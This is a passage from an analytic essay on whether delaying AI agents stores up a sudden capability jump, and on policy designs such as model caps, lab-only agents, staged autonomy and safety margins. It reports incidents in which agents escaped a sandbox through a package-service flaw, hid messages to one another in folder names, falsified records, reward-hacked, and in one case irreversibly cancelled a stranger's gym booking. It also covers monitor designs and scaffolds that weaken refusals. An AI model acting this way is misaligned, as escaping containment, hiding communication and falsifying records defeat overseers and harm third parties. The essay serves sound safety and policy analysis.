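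Companies have also used up some of the cheapest gains. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 cost about $1 million. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds that when OpenAI's reasoning models can make a gain by using 100 times as much computing power to answer, getting the same gain through reinforcement learning typically takes 10,000 times as much. He expects further increases on that scale to become impractical soon.

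This suggests that speeding up agents by a day now returns less time later than it did in 2023. Fewer easy improvements remain for a later rush of investment to find. Larger projects are also slower to expand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that the wait between starting a project and releasing its product grows with the computing power involved.

It is less clear that r was ever as high as 0.5. If early work on agents uses up later progress, the heavy investment since 2023 should eventually cause a slowdown, but agents' time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November 2026. One researcher answered Christiano with preliminary data on AI and other technologies, in which large advances did not seem to slow later progress. The dataset was small and the analysis informal, but the result would fit an r near zero.

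The value could even be negative. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that early gains compound, so speeding up AI slightly now can make dangerous AI arrive much sooner. It also objects that nobody can remove an overhang without making AI more capable. Its example is step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting. A small circle of users knew about it for years, and AI companies began training models to do it once it became public. Conjecture thinks the delay between private discovery and public knowledge slowed progress considerably.

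Christiano draws the opposite lesson from the same technique. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, so he thinks others would soon have found it anyway. He also argues that compounding has limits, because building chips, training researchers and developing products all take time. But Conjecture's argument has become stronger now that agents help build new models and may shorten some of this work.

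Short delays are easier to defend on this argument than long ones. Today r is probably low for a one-day delay, because companies have put a lot of money and effort into agents. If they stopped working on agents for three years but kept spending on models, agents would become neglected again, and r would rise towards the level Christiano had in mind.

### A side effect set against the main effect

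*Against argument from overhang risk*, a forum post drafted in August 2023, criticises how people use overhangs to argue against pausing AI. It argues that a pause's first-order effect is to postpone dangerous AI, and that the overhang is a second-order effect. It says that second-order effects are sometimes larger, but that people should assume they aren't until they have examined a particular proposal. For instance, if dangerous AI would have arrived during the pause, the pause gains time whatever happens afterwards.

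The author also expects catch-up to be slow and incomplete. Like Heninger, the author thinks a pause would drive away money and people. Much of the lost work has to happen in a fixed order, so spending more afterwards could not replace it all at once. A commenter replied that three years of better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make the first large training run after a pause about 32,000 times larger in effect. The author answered that this assumes chipmakers and investors would ignore the pause. The commenter's side pointed out that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and for running existing models.

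If only agents were delayed, chat products would sustain much of the demand for chips and models, so the commenter is mostly right about those. The author's point applies better to practice environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees say that the hardest part of producing more environments is managing the people who write the tasks and checking their work. A company could not gain three years of that experience within a week of a delay ending.

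An overhang takes away late time only if developers use it up faster than AI would have advanced anyway. In the three-year example, the delay adds 18 months during which agents can do tasks of at most 8 minutes. Without a delay, agents would have needed another 18 months to get from 8-minute tasks to 64-minute ones. If adding agency takes three months instead, people lose 15 of those later months in exchange for 18 earlier ones, so r is 15/18, or 0.83. The other rows follow in the same way, ignoring any progress in the models while developers add agency:

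| Time needed to add agency | Later months lost | r | The delay is harmful if v is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 0.83 | above 1.2 |
| 6 months | 12 | 0.67 | above 1.5 |
| 9 months | 9 | 0.5 | above 2 |
| 12 months | 6 | 0.33 | above 3 |
| 18 months | 0 | 0 | never |

Reinforcement learning for longer tasks would take perhaps six months to a year, and Christiano's 0.5 is in the middle of that range. At v = 2, the delay does some harm if developers need six months and some good if they need twelve. If they could add agency only at the pace of the recent speed-up, the rise would take about 21 months and people would lose no late time. The timing argument against a delay is therefore strong if scaffolds and light training are enough, but weak if agents need long reinforcement learning.

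### What a later day is worth

Events since 2023 support Christiano's expectation that later days would be more useful. One week of behaviour by the agents involved in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack probably taught researchers more about dangerous agents than several weeks of studying AutoGPT could have in 2023. Politicians are paying more attention too. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, describes researchers and decision-makers as increasingly concerned and calls a slowdown relatively likely.

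However, anyone deciding on a delay today has to compare 2026 with later years, and the same events have made a day in 2026 more valuable. Researchers already have realistic agents to study, so v may now be below 2, though it would stay high if much stronger agents behaved in new ways. Geoffrey Irving, who leads research at the new safety organisation Resolution, told Reed in June 2026 that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, even good research on today's agents may miss the problems that matter most.

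Later researchers will also have better AI to help them. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Cotra argued for redirecting AI labour towards the problems AI creates. Better AI help seems to raise v, but Christiano thought that a matching fall in r cancels this out. If AI doubles the speed of all research, for example, each later day achieves twice as much, so v rises from 2 to 4. But work done in advance then saves only half as many days, so r falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and rv is still 1. The two changes don't cancel if people direct AI's help mainly to safety, which would raise v more than it lowered r.

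A single number for v also hides differences within the later period. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he deliberately defines loosely. He assumes that safety progress is moderate before AGI exists, then very fast for some weeks or months once researchers can test the real system, which he calls a "safety windfall". Progress stays fast for about a year, returns to roughly its old rate for several years, and then becomes very slow. Under many of his assumptions, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. In one result, where AGI would normally take five years, it is best to launch after 1.3 years.

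If agents follow the same pattern, the first days with each new level of ability are the most valuable for safety work. A jump from 8-minute to 64-minute tasks in a few weeks would remove most of those days for the levels in between. Losing the same amount of time two years later would matter much less. But Bostrom's rates of safety progress are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much safety progress those first days bring.

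Bostrom's model also differs from Christiano's in counting delay as a harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who gives future generations much weight could accept a far longer wait for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

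### Whether anyone could use the time

Extra time late in development is worth little if competition prevents companies from using it. A company that pauses to test its agents while several rivals are months behind may lose its lead, so it might test less when tests would reveal most. Bostrom thinks competition and technical difficulty make the period before AGI hard to change, but that leaders may have more choice once they have the system. His strategy depends on that choice, because a company that hurries to AGI and then can't pause takes the risk without getting time to make the system safer.

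OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that companies can use time late in AI development for safety even in a close race. But they paused only after a serious failure, and Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks, while the timing argument is about years.

The same doubt applies to time gained now. Another comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would help only to the extent that people used it to set up ways of governing AI afterwards. Bostrom warns that if a delay comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (August 2026) adds that an ineffective pause can use up political support and the lead over other developers, but that a simple slowdown is still probably better than nothing.

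### The danger of the jump itself

The formula counts days but leaves out how dangerous a rapid rise is in itself. A sudden jump could give one company or country a decisive advantage, or cause many accidents at once. Let c be this extra danger, measured in present days that people would give up to avoid it. A delay of D days is then worth

D × (1 − rv) − c

If r is 0.4 and v is 2, a one-year delay gains the equivalent of 73 days, and it does net harm if c is more than 73 days. Shorter warning time doesn't belong in c, because v already covers it. Nobody has a good estimate of c, but it probably grows with the length of the delay.

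Forethought, a research organisation, raised a similar concern in July 2026 about a much larger plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan stops software progress while the world keeps building computers. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it could take as little as a day.

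These figures assume that AI is already on the verge of such an explosion when the pause starts, so they would greatly exaggerate the danger of a short delay on today's agents. But the mechanism is similar, because computers and models would both keep improving while agents were delayed. The agreement might also be fragile. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes that the government does what its authors recommend.

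### A delay that becomes permanent

The calculation assumes that the delay ends. Heninger argues that temporary bans tend to last, because the people who won the ban are still there when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. For example, American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines after a conference the next year. The rules have since loosened but are still stricter than they were before the ban.

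If a delay on agents became permanent and everyone obeyed it, there would be no sudden jump in capability and no time lost later. People would also never get the benefits of stronger agents, and Bostrom counts a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. Someone who thinks strong agents are very likely to cause a catastrophe would consider the same outcome a success. But if the models kept improving, the ban would have to hold every year, and the later a developer broke it, the stronger the model they would start from.

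## Ways to delay agents without storing up a large jump

A delay stores up a large jump when models keep improving while nobody builds agents from them, studies how those agents fail, or finds out what they could do. A government or a group of companies could change any of these conditions and still delay agents. It could limit model training as well as agents, allow agents in the laboratory but not on the market, publish test results, loosen permissions in stages, or restrict models early to allow for later improvements.

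### Limiting models along with agents

In the three-year example, systems go from 1-minute tasks to 8-minute tasks during the delay, and adding agency then takes them to 64 minutes. If developers also stopped improving models, the same agent methods would still produce an eightfold jump, but only from 1 minute to 8. If better models gain more from agency, as in the case where a equals m, freezing the models removes the jump altogether. *The Agency Overhang* used similar reasoning when it called on developers to stop training stronger models.

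In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay last revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) wants limits on both AI agents and their underlying models. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead. The essay's website lists measures that include tracking the computing power AI developers use, setting hard caps on it through law and hardware, and making developers of highly autonomous, general systems strictly liable for them. The caps would hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level. People could still decide to go further after a global dialogue, if they had strong safety guarantees.

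These caps deal with part of the overhang, because the proposal doesn't rely on keeping an increasingly powerful model as a tool. But a model of roughly human ability could still become much more useful once somebody put it in a good scaffold, so the caps would have to be set some way below the level at which agents become dangerous.

Capping models also revives the original worry about hardware. If the computing power used to train the largest models would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a training run could be 64 times as large when a three-year cap ends. That run would take months, longer than building a scaffold, but it would improve models and agents together. Aguirre sets no date for lifting the caps, so companies would at least have no deadline to prepare for.

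Under a limit on training better models, people could study today's agents thoroughly, but they would get no warnings about stronger ones. Anyone who broke the limit would have to train a better model before building a better agent, which takes more time and computing power than writing a scaffold. The main drawback is that everyone also gives up better chat models.

### Intelligence without goals

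The Scientist AI proposal aims to let AI systems become more intelligent without becoming agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goals. Their system would be highly intelligent but would have very little means to act and no goals. One part generates theories that explain its data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system keeps no memory of earlier questions. Scientists could use it for research, and companies could use it to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

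The Scientist AI proposal looks like a plan for building an agency overhang, and Bengio and colleagues recognise the danger. Somebody could ask a Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out its answer, report what happened and ask again. Ordinary scaffolds use the same loop, and a weak agent could use it to borrow a strong tool's planning. They propose surrounding the system with technical guardrails, security and law. They accept that regulations and treaties can't rule out someone turning it into a hostile agent, and suggest that people may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against one. The proposal therefore tries to control who can exploit the overhang, which can still grow. As the system improved, a thief who stole it without its guardrails would gain more by making it an agent.

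*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea with a predictor that would be rewarded in training for explaining a fixed set of data and never for the effects of its answers. Any agency the system needs would come from separate scaffold code that people can inspect. The predictor would estimate the harm each proposed action might do, and the system would block any action that raised the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by more than a set threshold compared with doing nothing. For example, a threshold of 1 would block an action that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because the log-odds would rise by about 2.3.

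The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that does serious harm through hidden goals. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in its training would push it to do that. However, the paper gives only the requirements for a procedure that converts ordinary text into the training data the method needs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents itself. If it succeeds, the people who know most about a Scientist AI's guardrails would be the first to add agency to it.

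### Building agents without releasing them

If a delay bans only the release of agents, engineers still learn to build them and still get warnings from their tests. A company that breaks the ban gains a much smaller lead than it would under a complete stop, because its rivals already have agents too. But for the public, the jump could be even more sudden than after a complete stop. In the three-year example, companies could start selling 64-minute agents the day the ban ended.

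Keeping agents in a laboratory is hard because a realistic test has to give them useful tools, and each tool is a possible way out. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, trace the incidents of that summer to faults in both the models and the systems around them. OpenAI's supposedly isolated test environment had limited internet access so that agents could install software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and used it to reach the wider internet. They also left messages for one another there, later in the names of folders.

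Lu and Bengio recommend several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same thing. A supervisory model such as the Scientist AI would forecast the consequences of an action, and ordinary software would check whether the agent had permission to take it. A separate monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent couldn't notice the monitor or alter its records. Such a monitor would have been useful in July, when some agents tried to falsify their records.

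Laboratory tests can also miss problems that arise in ordinary use. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked a personal agent, running on Claude, whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person in first place. He told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. Few testers would have thought to try a gym's booking system, but a small release to supervised users could reveal some of these problems while the wider release was still delayed.

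### Publishing what tests show

Publishing test results lets people see how large the gap is, though it doesn't make the gap smaller. In 2023, Christiano argued for sharing information about agents, including the test tasks, the scores, and descriptions of what agents did well and badly. He thought companies that underestimated their models would spend too little on security, and that governments responded mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. Outsiders would learn the most, because people who worked with the models every day already had a good sense of them. Publishing matters even more during a delay, when outsiders would have no agents to try themselves.

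The results could also help a latecomer by showing which approaches work and which abilities are within reach. One commenter on Christiano's post worried that companies would compete for the highest scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best score on each task across all the models tested. Governments would then know what was possible, and no company would have a result to advertise.

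A critic of evaluation groups has argued that evaluators who make a weak effort to bring out a model's abilities reassure people falsely, while those who make a strong effort are developing better agents in public. This dilemma is less serious for scaffolds, because METR's simple scaffolds did about as well as the leading commercial ones, so evaluators can get a good estimate without inventing anything new. It is a real problem for reinforcement learning, because finding out what months of training would add means doing much of the training. Under a strict delay, the published results would therefore be least informative about what is probably the largest part of the jump.

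### Raising autonomy in steps

A delay could also apply to what agents may do, while developers go on improving what they can do. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels by how much the model controls:

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
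| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and colleagues went through 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and found that many of the risks grow as people hand over control. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that people still partly control. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues respond to people who ignore differences between agents and to people who want full autonomy, but they don't address the worry about an overhang.

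Their proposal avoids much of that worry because people would keep building and using agents below the top level. The top level is hard to define now that coding agents write and run new code every day, usually inside a sandbox or under permission rules. Mitchell and colleagues object to code that goes beyond predefined constraints, so a ban would have to spell out those constraints. Keeping a person in charge is also less protective than the missile example suggests. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers let a clearly dangerous command through.

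Permissions could expand as evidence accumulates, as in the Utah prescribing pilot. Agents can produce this evidence faster than doctors because they act more often. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions fail badly, a tester needs about 30,000 actions in a row without a bad failure. A large group of agents could complete that many within days. But the result would mean little if the agents behaved better in tests than in real use, or if the test actions were easier than the real ones.

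The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats models' ability to recognise tests as a major problem but doesn't propose a delay. A companion report on agents offers ten principles, some of which limit autonomy directly, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure that people can interrupt it and oversee its work. A company could loosen each of these limits separately. The Consensus also describes doubts about reliability and security as a main obstacle to adoption, so its implied answer to unused ability is to make agents trustworthy enough for people to use.

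Limits raised in steps can still fall behind what agents can do. Suppose the length of task agents can handle grows tenfold a year, while regulators double the permitted length every six months. After two years, agents could handle tasks 100 times as long as at the start but would be allowed only tasks 16 times as long, a gap of about sixfold. People could at least see the gap, because the agents would be in use and under study. But a single decision could close it, and anyone with a capable agent could get ahead by ignoring the limits. Rivals with equally good agents could respond just as quickly, so the lead would be short unless those rivals kept to the limits.

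### Leaving a safety margin

A company that assesses a model today is also making a judgement about what people will do with it later. If agents become dangerous when they can handle tasks of length T, and better methods multiply what a fixed model can do by g each year, a model that people will use for t years should face restrictions once it reaches

T / gᵗ

Suppose the danger begins at four-hour tasks and g is 2. A company that reassesses its model every year should restrict it at two hours. If it publishes the model's parameters, and people will still be using them in three years, the limit falls to 30 minutes.

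Nobody knows the right value of g. Six months of new Qwen Code releases brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the margin for better scaffolds can be small. Training can add much more, as OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 did. A company that sells access to a closed model controls most of its further training, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so open models need a larger margin. One attempt to forecast how quickly such gains accumulate concluded that there was too little data, partly because nobody knew how well different techniques work together.

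Later changes can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four recent GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first on their own and then inside five scaffolds for scientific work. The scaffolds could make the models more likely to comply, even with direct requests. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies mostly failed against the models alone but were highly successful against the agents. Testing whether a chat model refuses harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent built on it will refuse them.

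Scaffolds can also make agents safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an experiment in which an automated search for better arrangements of several agents improved a safety measure by 79.4%. It also cites a study of 750 tasks for AI systems that act in physical or simulated surroundings, where agent design affected safety more than the choice of model did. So an assessor should try several plausible scaffolds and set the margin from the worst result.

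A margin doesn't change the gap, but it makes people respond to it sooner. It provides no new warnings about how agents behave, but it limits what a latecomer can gain, because restrictions begin before the model is strong enough for expected improvements to make it dangerous. Unexpected improvements are harder to allow for. A margin based on ordinary prompting in 2021 would not have covered the effect of "Let's think step by step" on GPT-3. Companies also have a commercial reason to argue for a small margin, since a larger one restricts models that are still safe.

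### Agents built from readable steps

A rule could also distinguish agents by how developers make them. Agency can come from a scaffold that splits a task into parts and passes each one to the model in plain language, or from end-to-end training, which rewards the model for the final result and lets it work out the steps. If scaffold-built agents are easier to control, a government could allow them and restrict those trained end to end.

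In 2023 Christiano thought language model agents built with scaffolds were much easier to control. People could read each sub-task, and the model would choose steps that a person would approve of. A scaffold that did more of the work would also let a weaker model reach the same level of ability, and he considered weaker models less likely to hide their aims. Another essay from that year pointed out that people could both read such an agent's deliberate reasoning and write its goals. It suggested training models to answer small questions helpfully and truthfully, but not to succeed at large projects in the world.

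A commenter on Christiano's post replied that AutoGPT did not work, and that splitting tasks into readable parts improved performance on almost nothing. The commenter expected companies to train models in complicated, game-like environments that required long planning, and thought the resulting agents would be among the hardest kinds to check. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make agents only marginally better. He offered to bet that written reasoning and tool use would become increasingly important.

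The commenter was largely right about training. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks probably caused much of the rise in agents' time horizons, and elaborate scaffolds now often do no better than a plain loop. Christiano was right that reasoning and tools would matter more, and today's agents still write out much of their reasoning in words. Lu and Bengio quote an agent that talked itself into joining the attack on outside systems in July: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators could read this reasoning afterwards, but it prevented nothing at the time because OpenAI was not monitoring it in those tests.

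Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking. The July agents cheated on a large scale, but they are a poor test of his case for scaffolds because their developers had trained them in much the way he hoped to avoid.

Allowing only scaffold-built agents would now leave most of the overhang in place. If scaffolds supply a third of the agent methods in the three-year example, the permitted agents would reach 16-minute tasks, and lifting the restriction would still allow a fourfold rise, to 64-minute tasks. That rise would be smaller than the jump after a full ban, and slower because it would take months of training. People would also have had three years of experience with weaker agents.

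However, the rule would be hard to write, because developers have already trained the leading models to use tools, so putting one in a readable scaffold doesn't produce the kind of agent Christiano described. Even in 2023, he doubted that a ban on reinforcement learning would work, because developers could get similar effects by other methods and inspectors would have to monitor how people used models as well as how they trained them. He thought a limit on model size would be easier to enforce. He also favoured a compromise in which an overseer scores each step by whether it looks sensible, and training ignores how the task turns out. The 2026 version of the Scientist AI goes further by putting agency in readable code around a model that has never been trained with reinforcement learning. That would avoid the problem with existing models, but only if somebody can build a predictor that can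 compete with them.

### How each design can fail

| Design | Effect on the gap | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit models along with agents | The jump ends lower and may disappear | Computers keep improving, so models and agents leap ahead together when the limit ends |
| Build and test agents without releasing them | The gap closes inside companies but not for the public | Agents escape their tests, or companies use them privately |
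| Publish what tests show | The gap remains, but people know more about its size | Tests miss what further training would add |
| Raise autonomy in steps | Permissions lag behind ability | The steps are too slow, and somebody then removes the limits all at once |
| Leave a safety margin | The gap remains, but restrictions begin earlier | A new method adds more than the margin allowed for |
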